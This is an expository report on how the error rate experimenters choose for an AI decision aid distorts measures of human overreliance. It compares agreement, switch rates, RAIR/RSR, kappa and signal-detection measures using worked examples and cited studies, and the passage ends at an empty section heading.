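# How the Error Rate Chosen for a Decision Aid Shapes Estimates of Overreliance

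## The aid's error rate and the measures of overreliance

A decision aid recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. For example, a program may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, or a language model may tell a buyer whether a used car is overpriced. Overreliance means following such a recommendation when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Someone who doubts an aid may still follow it to save time, so a questionnaire about trust is not enough to determine how much people overrely.

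Evidence on overreliance usually comes from experiments in which participants work through a series of cases with an aid that sometimes errs, and researchers count how often participants follow its advice. The experimenter nearly always chooses the aid's error rate, and that choice affects most of the numbers the study reports.

### One trial, with and without a first answer

In the simpler format, the participant sees the case and the advice together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used this format with 240 people in Germany and Austria. Each trial showed photographs of a used car, its specifications, the asking price and a verdict of "Reasonable" or "Overpriced" from the language model GPT-5.1. After at least 20 seconds, participants gave their own verdict. Each session had sixteen listings, and GPT-5.1 was wrong on four. Participants who saw only its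 overall verdict, with no explanation, followed it on 67.8% of the trials where it was right and on about 56% of the trials where it was wrong.

That 56% is hard to interpret. Some of these participants would have judged the price reasonable without the aid, while others would have called it overpriced but followed the model instead. Both groups gave the same answer, and because every condition in the experiment included advice, the data can't be used to tell them apart.

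The other format adds an initial answer, which the participant gives before seeing the aid's advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning questions, each with a short paragraph and four options. Participants first chose an option alone, then saw the question again with the aid's choice next to their own and could keep or change their answer. Each trial yields a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, after older work on how people take advice from other people.

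Most experiments now ask people to answer before they see the advice and then let them update. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequence of two or more steps, while four showed the advice at once (a few did both). But Zana Buçinca and co-authors, whose work He and colleagues summarise, used answering first as one of several treatments meant to reduce overreliance, and the treatments did reduce it. People in a study that records first answers are therefore probably more careful than people in a study that does not, so figures from the two formats may not be comparable.

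### How experimenters set the error rate

*Aid accuracy* (*a*), which automation researchers call "reliability", is the share of trials on which the aid's advice is correct. The *error rate*, 1 − *a*, is the share of *error trials*, those on which the advice is wrong. *Unaided accuracy* (*h*) is the share of trials that a person gets right without the aid. In the used-car experiment, *a* was 0.75 and the error rate was 0.25, but *h* is unknown.

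Experimenters fix *a* in one of two ways, the first of which is to invent the advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In the easier mazes, each participant completed thirty test trials, and the suggestion was wrong on exactly six, in random positions. The researchers chose 80% accuracy because people in pilot studies had solved 83.5% of the mazes unaided, and they wanted an aid about as good as its users, so that its accuracy gave nobody an extra reason to rely on it or ignore it. They did not tell participants how accurate the aid was, so participants could judge this only from ten training trials with feedback, two of which included a wrong suggestion.

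Other experimenters select from a real model's output, but they usually still set the error rate themselves. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained two models to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart from lists of symptoms. On test cases the first model was right 81.9% of the time and the second 73.2%. The researchers then drew 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, and their 46 participants worked through all 120. The aid was therefore wrong in half the cases participants saw, although the models had erred in only about one in five and one in four test cases. The researchers chose this split to keep the visible accuracy equal between the two models and to have plenty of errors to analyse. Mishra and colleagues likewise selected three correct predictions for every incorrect one, both among cars where the model's separate readings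 of photographs and specifications agreed and among cars where they conflicted.

Raees and Papangelis count 15 of their 22 experiments as using an actual AI system and seven as using a simulated one. The distinction matters for realism, since a real model makes its own kinds of mistakes. It matters much less for the error rate, because experimenters can give a real model's advice any accuracy by sampling which cases to show. Overreliance should be calculated using the accuracy of the advice participants saw, which is missing from a paper that reports only the model's test accuracy.

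### Five measures and their formulas

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of all trials on which the final answer matches the advice. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the aid's answer. Papers often call these the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Neither measure distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. The *rate of following wrong advice* is the agreement rate on error trials alone.

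Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the other two measures in 2023, and Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) define them term by term in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of trials on which the person ended with the right answer, out of those on which the person was first wrong and the aid was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of trials on which the person kept the right answer, out of those on which the person was first right and the aid was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The number of trials in the denominator of RSR matters, so this report calls them *usable error trials*. They are the error trials on which the person's first answer was right, so a switch can be seen as harm done by the advice.

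To illustrate the formulas, suppose a person answers 40 two-option questions with an aid that is right on 30 and wrong on 10. On the 30, the person's first answer is right 21 times and wrong 9 times, and the person switches to the aid's correct answer on 6 of those 9. On the 10 error trials, the first answer is right 7 times, and the person switches to the aid's wrong answer on 3 of those 7. On the other 3 error trials, the person's first answer is the same wrong answer as the aid's. Whenever the first answer matches the aid's, the person keeps it.

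| Measure | Formula | Needs a first answer? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all trials | No | 33 ÷ 40 = 83% |
| Switch rate | changes to the aid's answer ÷ trials with an initial disagreement | Yes | 9 ÷ 16 = 56% |
| Rate of following wrong advice | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ error trials | No | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| RAIR | right final answers after a wrong first answer and right advice ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | Yes | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 |
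| RSR | right final answers after a right first answer and wrong advice ÷ usable error trials | Yes | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 |

When there are two options and the person and the aid disagree, one of them is right. The 16 disagreements therefore consist of the 9 trials used to compute RAIR and the 7 used to compute RSR, and the switch rate is an average of RAIR and 1 − RSR, weighted 9 to 7. This doesn't hold with more options, because the person and the aid can choose different wrong answers, as they can in the four-option questions that He and colleagues used. Switching on such a trial raises the switch rate but doesn't affect RAIR or RSR.

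All three measures that need a first answer deliberately exclude the trials on which that answer matched the aid's advice. Von Felten and colleagues point out that on such trials nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or simply held the same view. The agreement rate and the rate of following wrong advice include those trials, which is unavoidable in a format without a first answer.

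Among the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 reported the accuracy of the final decision, 13 a measure they called over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight the agreement rate. The review's text says eight reported the switch rate, but its appendix lists seven. The reviewers excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, on the grounds that these measures do not show whether reliance was appropriate. The wider literature must therefore use agreement and switching more often than these counts suggest.

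### Three denominators for "overreliance"

The 13 experiments that report over-reliance may not have measured the same thing, because researchers use that term for rates calculated over different sets of trials.

Vasconcelos and colleagues divide by all error trials. They define overreliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted, which is the same as the rate of following wrong advice. By this measure, the person in the example has an overreliance of 60%. Half of that comes from the three trials on which the person had already reached the same wrong answer alone, so the advice did not visibly change it. The number of options also affects this measure. On a two-option question, anyone who answers an error trial incorrectly must match the aid, so random guessing produces 50% overreliance. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose mazes with four exits, where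 guessing produces 25%.

von Felten and colleagues use the word more narrowly. For them over-reliance occurs only when the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person changed the answer. The matching rate divides by usable error trials and equals 1 − RSR, so the person in the example scores 3 out of 7, or 43%. The same event goes by other names elsewhere: He and colleagues call it negative AI reliance, and Casolin and colleagues list it as incorrect AI reliance.

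Raees and Papangelis give another version in the appendix of their review. They count the correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, and divide by all trials with an initial disagreement, which gives 3 out of 16, or 19%. But in the body of the review they describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, and in their table of answer patterns they apply the label, under what they call the traditional view, even when the person's first answer was already wrong. The definition in the text and the formula in the appendix therefore describe different quantities.

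The same person's overreliance rate in one session is therefore 60%, 43% or 19%, depending on the denominator. Dividing by all initial disagreements is the hardest choice to defend. Nine of the 16 disagreements in the example arose on trials where the aid was right, so overreliance was impossible on those trials, and their number depends on how often the experimenter let the aid be right. Dividing by usable error trials measures how often advice misleads people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Dividing by all error trials gives the share of the aid's mistakes that the person fails to catch. This share is what matters to an employer who has someone checking the aid, because the employer is equally affected whether that person was misled or would have missed the mistake anyway.

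### What the choice of error rate affects

The aid's error rate affects the measures of overreliance. Agreement, for example, rises with the aid's accuracy even among people who ignore the aid, because people who are usually right will often match an aid that is usually right. The error rate can also change whether a design appears to improve accuracy. When Mishra and colleagues displayed the model's separate readings of photographs and specifications, participants followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.2%, up from 58.1%). Accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant. If the aid had been wrong on half the trials, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy slightly.

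The error rate also limits how many trials can be used to measure overreliance. Each participant in the used-car experiment had four error trials. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the advice was wrong on two questions in each batch of six. Of these, only the ones that a participant had first answered correctly could count toward RSR. An accurate aid is more like the systems people use, but it gives researchers very few trials for measuring overreliance.

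Finally, differences in error rate make results hard to compare across studies. Published designs range from aids that are wrong half the time to aids that fail once or twice in a session. If the maze experiments and the disease-screening experiment yield different levels of overreliance, readers cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether the gap comes from the participants, the task, the denominator or the aids' error rates (one trial in five versus one in two).

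## Separating reliance from the agreement that accuracy alone produces

Competent people often reach the same answers as an accurate aid even when they ignore it, so agreement reflects competence as well as reliance. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect is, which measures it distorts, and which corrections remove it.

### Agreement expected from someone who ignores the aid

Take a two-option task and a participant who never looks at the advice. The participant and the aid can both be right, which happens on a share *ah* of trials. They can also both be wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), and with only two options they then give the same wrong answer. The expected agreement rate is the sum:

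*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

A participant who ignores the aid and is right on 75% of trials would still be expected to agree with it on 55% of trials when its accuracy is 0.60, 70% when it is 0.90 and 72.5% when it is 0.95. A researcher who saw only these agreement rates might conclude that people rely more on better aids.

Rewriting the same formula as (1 − *h*) + *a*(2*h* − 1) shows how much agreement depends on the aid's accuracy. When *h* is 0.75, every ten points of aid accuracy add five points of agreement. When *h* is 0.5, as with guessing, agreement stays at 50% however accurate the aid is. The distortion is therefore largest in tasks that people do well. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares human and machine vision, uses the same formula to show that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases.

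With more than two options, two wrong answers may differ. If there are *k* options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong ones, the expected agreement rate is:

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)/(*k* − 1)

With four options and *h* at 0.75, the formula gives 48%, 68% and 72% for the same three aids. The extra options lower the baseline but make it rise faster, by almost seven points for every ten points of aid accuracy. In the four-exit maze experiment, a participant who ignored every suggestion but was as good at mazes as the pilot participants would have matched about 68% of the suggestions. In practice, wrong answers often cluster on one option. If the person and the aid both tend to choose the same wrong option, agreement is higher than the formula predicts, up to the two-option figure.

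### When the aid errs on hard cases

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the person is as likely to be right on error trials as on other trials. This is often false because the same trials can be hard for both the person and the aid, as when a photograph is blurred. Let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the person's unaided accuracy on trials where the aid is right and on error trials, respectively. With two options, someone who ignores the aid agrees with it at a rate of *ah*₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*₀), which is higher than the rate under independence by 2*a*(1 − *a*)(*h*₁ − *h*₀).

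Suppose an aid is right on 90% of trials, and a person is right on 80% of the trials where the aid is right but only 30% of the trials where it is wrong. The person's overall accuracy is 75%. They match the aid on 79% of trials without having looked at it, compared with the 70% expected if their errors were independent of the aid's.

Research on image classification suggests that some overlap of this kind is normal. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models, compares models' errors with people's on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than their accuracies predict and 1 means they err on exactly the same images. Its values range from 0.15 to 0.45. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that people and models still differ a good deal, but any value above zero means the independence formula gives too low a baseline.

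The relation between *h*₀ and *h*₁ also depends on how the experimenter produces the advice. In the maze experiment, the wrong suggestions came at random positions, so there was little reason to expect them to fall more often on the harder mazes. A real model's mistakes tend to fall on the cases that are hard for the model, which may also be hard for people. If the experimenter instead picks mistakes that people easily spot, *h*₀ is higher than *h*₁ and agreement falls below the independent figure.

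### One person working with two aids

To see how an aid's accuracy affects each measure, suppose a person completes 100 two-option trials, is right on 75% of them unaided, and errs independently of the aid. When their first answer differs from the advice, they switch 80% of the time if the advice is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. When their first answer matches the advice, they keep it. The table shows the average number of trials of each kind for aids with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.90.

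| Advice | First answer | Trials at *a* = 0.60 | Trials at *a* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 67.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 (12 switches) | 22.5 (18 switches) |
| Wrong | Right | 30 (12 switches) | 7.5 (3 switches) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 2.5 |

Those counts give the following results:

| Measure | *a* = 0.60 | *a* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 79% | 91% |
| Switch rate | 53% | 70% |
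| Harmful switches ÷ initial disagreements | 27% | 10% |
| Wrong advice followed per 100 trials | 22 | 5.5 |
| Rate of following wrong advice | 55% | 55% |
| Harmful switches ÷ usable error trials | 40% | 40% |

The person behaves in exactly the same way with both aids. With the more accurate aid, however, the agreement rate and the switch rate rise, which looks like greater reliance. Harmful switches per disagreement fall by more than half and wrong advice followed per 100 trials falls by three-quarters, which looks like less overreliance. Two researchers who studied this person with different aids, or who chose different measures, could publish opposite conclusions.

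All four measures that change have denominators that mix trials with right advice and trials with wrong advice. The person ends up matching 95% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice, and the agreement rate is an average of those two figures weighted by the aid's accuracy. The switch rate changes for a similar reason. The advice is right in a third of the disagreements with the weaker aid (15 of 45) and three-quarters of them with the stronger one (22.5 of 30). Because this person switches more readily to right advice, their switch rate rises. It would stay the same only for someone who switched equally often to right and wrong advice.

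Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate expressed as a probability. This excludes trials where the two agree, so someone who ignores the aid scores zero however accurate it is. But the score of anyone who can partly tell right advice from wrong still depends on the aid's accuracy. Guo and colleagues compare measured reliance with the level that would earn the best expected result in the same experiment, rather than interpreting it alone.

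The number of wrong recommendations followed per 100 trials is useful to an employer who wants to know how many mistakes will get through. In this example, fewer get through only because the aid makes fewer, and the person still catches the same share of them. Real people may check a more accurate aid less carefully. A study can detect that change only with a measure that stays the same when accuracy alone changes, such as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow.

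### Corrections based on expected agreement

The simplest correction is to subtract the agreement expected from someone who ignores the aid. In the example, that leaves 79 − 55 = 24 points for the weaker aid and 91 − 70 = 21 points for the stronger one. The corrected figure is the number of switches per 100 trials. It falls slightly as the aid improves because there are fewer disagreements in which this person could switch.

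Cohen's kappa is a more common correction, which researchers often use to check whether two people label the same items alike. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when the observed agreement equals the expected agreement.

Ordinary kappa does not remove all the agreement that accuracy produces, because it calculates expected agreement only from how often each party gives each answer. If each of the two possible answers is correct half the time, and neither the person nor the aid favours one of them, expected agreement is 50% however accurate the aid is. Kappa in the example then rises from 0.58 to 0.82 as the aid becomes more accurate, although the person's behaviour has not changed. For someone who ignores the aid, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary kappa removes only the agreement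 expected from two parties who answer at random, and two parties who both know something about the task will agree more often than that.

A variant called error consistency comes closer to separating reliance from this agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed it for comparing people with image classifiers. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and calculates expected agreement from the two parties' accuracies using the formula for two options. *More Accurate, Less Human* explains that the result is zero exactly when the two parties' errors are independent. Someone who ignores the aid therefore scores zero whatever the aid's accuracy, provided the aid is no more or less likely to err on cases that people find hard.

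In the 100-trial example, error consistency between the final answers and the advice is similar for the weaker aid (0.53) and the stronger one (0.50), but it drops to 0.40 when the aid's accuracy is 0.95 and to about 0.25 when it is 0.98. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the measure still depends on both accuracies, and that it equals zero if one party is always right, however the other behaves. An aid that almost never errs therefore pushes the score towards zero.

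Klein and colleagues also show that if one party copies a fixed share of the other's answers and otherwise answers independently, kappa can equal the share copied. This holds when both give each answer equally often or, for error consistency, when they have equal accuracy. People taking advice don't fit this model well because they follow right advice more often than wrong advice. The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, whereas each participant in the used-car experiment judged only sixteen listings.

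### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Reporting right and wrong advice separately works better than any of these corrections. Each rate uses only one kind of trial, so changing the mix does not affect it. In the example, the person matches 95% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice with either aid. When they initially disagree with the advice, they accept it 80% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong, also with either aid. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Are You Really Sure?* that studies use both kinds of rate.

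If a person agrees with an aid 95% of the time when it is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong, their overall agreement rate is 0.95*a* + 0.55(1 − *a*) for any accuracy *a*, assuming their behaviour stays the same as accuracy changes. The overall rate alone isn't enough to work out the two separate rates, because many pairs of rates produce the same overall agreement.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that people can follow advice at the same overall rate but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an aid is right on two-thirds of trials and a person follows it on two-thirds of trials. The final answers are all right if the person rejects only wrong advice, but only a third are right if the person rejects only right advice. In their experiment on loan applications, where the advice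 was wrong on four of twelve test trials, they therefore reported how often people followed wrong recommendations as well as how often people followed recommendations overall.

If the aid is accurate, the separate rate for wrong advice is based on very few trials, so it varies a lot by chance. It also depends on which cases the aid gets wrong. If the person in the example were right unaided on only 30% of the error trials, and still switched to wrong advice on 40% of those, they would follow 82% of wrong advice instead of 55%. A better model's remaining mistakes may be mostly on harder cases, which would make people seem to overrely on it more.

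### Sensitivity and bias

If one group accepts more right advice and more wrong advice than another, the two rates don't show whether it is only more willing to accept advice or also differs in how well it tells good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate willingness from discernment.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to trials where the person and the AI initially disagree. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The theory supposes that each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less convincing, that right advice is more convincing on average, and that the person accepts whatever passes some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance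 between the average convincingness of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Their formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The person in the example has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. The negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. Both d′ and c are the same whether the aid's accuracy is 0.60 or 0.90, because they depend only on the two rates.

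Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake video detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were also reluctant to switch. The low switch rate alone would have shown only the reluctance.

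d′ depends heavily on which trials are included. If a researcher used every trial instead of only the disagreements, someone who ignored the aid and was right 75% of the time would have a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Their d′ of 1.35 would appear to show that they could tell good advice from bad, but it would reflect only their skill at the task.

Short sessions cause another problem because a participant may never accept wrong advice, which makes the false-alarm rate zero and d′ infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction whenever a rate was 0 or 1. But the correction's effect depends on the number of trials,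 so d′ again depends on the aid's error rate, which using separate rates for right and wrong advice had prevented. For example, if a participant accepts 80% of right advice and no wrong advice, their corrected d′ is 1.81 with two usable error trials and 2.82 with twenty.

The formulas also assume that right advice varies as much in how convincing it is as wrong advice does. If it doesn't, a person who only becomes more willing to accept advice can appear to get better or worse at judging it. One pair of rates isn't enough to test this assumption, so it makes sense to publish the rates alongside d′ and c.

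Finally, c and d′ can describe a different judgement. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of sixteen words, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Their hit rate is the share of themes that people detected, so c measures readiness to report a theme, whatever the AI recommended, and comparing it with c in the experiment by Berger and colleagues would be meaningless. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than a control group without AI (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the display), while overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. Without the control group, Benk and Miller could not have seen that recommendations shifted the threshold for reporting a theme.

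### Measuring how often people err without the aid

In the 100-trial example, the person's final answer matches the wrong advice on 55% of the error trials. On 25% of the error trials, the person had already reached the same wrong answer alone, so only the remaining 30 points are switches. As von Felten and colleagues argue, researchers must compare people's decisions with decisions that no advice has influenced. When participants see the case and the advice together, that comparison requires a group, or a set of trials, without the aid.

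Berger and colleagues provide evidence that people often make the same mistakes as an AI even without seeing its advice. They tested a scheme in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, settles disagreements between a first person and the AI. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time. In an experiment without a baseline, all of those answers would count as overreliance.

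*AI Knows Best?*, a study of tutoring by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest example. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to judge whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective. Each participant judged twenty responses with each of five displays, including one with no AI advice and one with only GPT-4's verdict. GPT-4 was wrong about four of the twenty responses in each display. Chen and colleagues define over-reliance as making an incorrect decision by following an incorrect suggestion, but they also calculated it for the display with no AI, where it can only mean getting a case wrong that GPT-4 also got wrong.

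| Group | Wrong where GPT-4 was wrong, no advice | Wrong where GPT-4 was wrong, verdict shown | Wrong where GPT-4 was right, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 25.1% |
| Prolific participants | 53.6% | 75.5% | 22.3% |

Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the tutors still agreed with 51.6% of the incorrect ones. Calling this overreliance would be misleading, but Chen and colleagues used the figure as a valuable baseline. Compared with the baseline, seeing GPT-4's verdict raised errors by about 14 points among the tutors and 22 points among the Prolific participants. Over 70% of what a study without the baseline would have counted as overreliance was present without any AI. The two groups did about equally badly on these cases without advice, so the Prolific participants' higher error rate with advice probably comes from their response to it.

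The last column shows that GPT-4 erred on cases that were hard for people too. Without advice, both groups were wrong at least twice as often on the cases GPT-4 got wrong as on the cases it got right. The tutors matched GPT-4's hidden verdicts on about 70% of cases and the Prolific participants on about 73%, compared with about 62% and 63% if errors had been independent.

With a baseline, researchers can also estimate how often advice misleads people who would otherwise have been right, even if participants didn't answer before seeing the advice. For datasets with separate groups, Berger and colleagues divide the change that the advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. The group averages from the tutoring study give 14.4 ÷ 48.4, or about 30%, for the tutors and 21.9 ÷ 46.4, or about 47%, for the Prolific participants. These figures estimate 1 − RSR, the number of harmful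 switches per usable error trial.

This estimate is rougher than one based on first answers. It captures only the net change, so if the advice leads one person towards the aid's answer and another away from it, the two cancel out. Berger and colleagues also calculate it case by case and set negative results to zero. With few people per case, this keeps chance movements towards the advice and discards those away from it, which can make people look more receptive than they are. Asking participants for a first answer avoids these problems but may make them more careful.

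The baseline has to come from the same error trials. The tutors were wrong on 30.4% of all cases when they worked alone. A researcher who subtracted that figure from the 66.0% would attribute a rise of about 36 points to the AI's advice, but the matched cases support a rise of only 14.

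## Deciding what counts as too much reliance at a given error rate

A matched baseline shows how much wrong advice people followed because they saw it, but not whether they should have acted differently. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong must either accept some wrong advice or turn down some right advice, and the aid's error rate determines which does more harm.

### When following the aid is the better bet

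When a person and an aid disagree on a two-option question and their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is right is:

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*]

The proportion of disagreements in which the aid is right is the share of trials on which only the aid is right, divided by the share on which either the aid or the person, but not both, is right. It exceeds one half whenever the aid's accuracy, *a*, is greater than the person's unaided accuracy, *h*. For a person who is right on 75% of trials unaided, the aid is right in 33% of disagreements when its accuracy is 0.60, 75% when it is 0.90 and 86% when it is 0.95.

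Comparing *a* with *h* works even if errors overlap or there are more than two options, because always following the aid gives an accuracy of *a* and always ignoring it gives *h*. Overlap does change how often the aid is right when it and the person disagree. In the earlier example of an aid with 0.90 accuracy that errs mostly on cases the person also finds hard, the aid is right in 86% of disagreements instead of 75%.

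Suppose a person with *h* at 0.75 works with a 0.90 aid and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Their best policy is to follow all of them. Over 100 trials, this corrects 22.5 of their own mistakes and introduces 7.5 new ones, so accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. But it also gives them the worst possible scores on both measures, since they follow 100% of wrong advice and have an RSR of zero.

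Having some ability to tell right advice from wrong doesn't always improve accuracy. The person in the earlier 100-trial example switched to right advice 80% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time. With a 0.90 aid, their final accuracy is 90%, the same as if they had followed all the advice. With a 0.95 aid it is 92.5%, which is 2.5 points lower than if they had followed all of it. With a 0.60 aid it is 75%, the same as working alone. This person's judgement gives better results than both always following the aid and working alone only when the aid's accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.90.

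### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual standard *outcome-graded reliance*. It treats accepting advice as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right and as overreliance if it is wrong. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which people should accept advice when they can expect the aid to do better than they would. Their example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on one of its rare mistakes, outcome grading counts that as overreliance.

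Fok and Weld also describe two loan applications with identical details and identical AI recommendations. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading requires the lender to accept the recommendation in one case and reject it in the other, although nothing distinguishes the two applications beforehand.

In strategy grading, it is hard to decide what information the expectation should use. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the aid's past record and the features of the case. A photographer, for instance, may trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. In experiments, even the past record can be ambiguous. In the disease-screening experiment, both models were right on more than 70% of test cases, but half the advice that participants saw was wrong. If a participant was right on 65% of cases unaided and knew only the models' test accuracy, following the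 advice would be sensible, but it would look excessive given the session's error rate.

### Cases that differ in difficulty

People often have some idea of which cases they find hard. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose chance of being right varies from case to case, and who takes the AI's answer whenever that chance falls below a cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the worker relies on the AI more. Accuracy rises until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, then falls. The best amount of reliance is therefore the share of disagreements in which the worker is less likely to be right than the AI. This share is larger when the AI is more accurate.

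For example, suppose the person with *h* at 0.75 is right on 95% of the easier half of cases and 55% of the harder half. They know which half each case belongs to, and the aid is equally accurate on both. The table shows their best policy on two-option questions.

| Aid accuracy | Best policy | Final accuracy | Rate of following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Ignore the aid | 75% | 25% |
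| 0.60 | Follow it on the hard half | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.90 | Follow it on the hard half | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.98 | Always follow it | 98% | 100% |

The 25% in the first row consists of cases where the person independently made the same mistake as the aid. By the last row, the rate has risen to 100% for someone who made the best available choice every time. So no single rate of following wrong advice can mark the point where reliance becomes excessive.

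### The cost of checking

Checking takes time and effort, which the policies above leave out. If a person will follow the aid unless a check reveals a mistake, checking pays when:

(1 − *a*) × chance of catching the error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer from the aid loses 1 point, checking an answer takes effort equivalent to 0.05 points, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the aid is 90% accurate, checking prevents an average loss of 0.08 points per trial, which outweighs the effort. If the aid is 95% accurate, checking prevents an average loss of only 0.04 points and isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is 6.25%.

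Someone who applies this rule misses 20% of the 0.90 aid's mistakes and all of the 0.95 aid's. Over 100 trials, they follow two wrong recommendations from the 0.90 aid and five from the 0.95 aid, although the 0.95 aid makes half as many mistakes. They are still better off with the 0.95 aid, because the combined loss from checks and missed errors falls from 7 to 5. In a study comparing the two aids, overreliance would appear to rise fivefold, from 20% to 100% of the aid's mistakes.

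*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a theoretical model published in 2026, includes the cost of redoing the work once a check has found a mistake. If that cost is 0.4, catching one of the 0.90 aid's errors saves only 0.6, and checking is no longer worthwhile. The model also gives the worker and the institution separate utilities. Suppose that redoing the work is free but the worker bears only half of the loss from a missed error. Checking the 0.90 aid then saves the worker 0.04, which is too little to justify the check, so the worker will sensibly skip it even though the employer would want it done.

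Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly explain overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its rewards. In one of their maze studies, with 114 participants, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. They count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, so it can result from a sensible choice.

People can also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI-written draft for a defect, with each extra minute less likely to reveal it than the last. If κ is the average time to find a defect, *R* the time to repair it and *c* the time lost if nobody catches it, checking saves time on average only when the AI's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, that threshold is about 0.85%.

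Above the threshold, someone who checks the ideal amount lets through the same number of defects however accurate the AI is, about 0.85 per 100 drafts here. They therefore miss about 8% of defects when 10% of drafts have one, and about 42% when 2% do. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo finds it fails under others. But under any search curve, a lower error rate never makes it worthwhile to check for longer.

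Lijo also calculates how much time workers lose by misjudging the AI's error rate. When the true rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, including time lost later to missed defects. A worker who believes it is ten times higher loses about seven minutes. On this approach, too much reliance means checking less than the true error rate warrants, and how serious it is depends on how much time is lost by skipping those checks.

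### Splitting the loss into two parts

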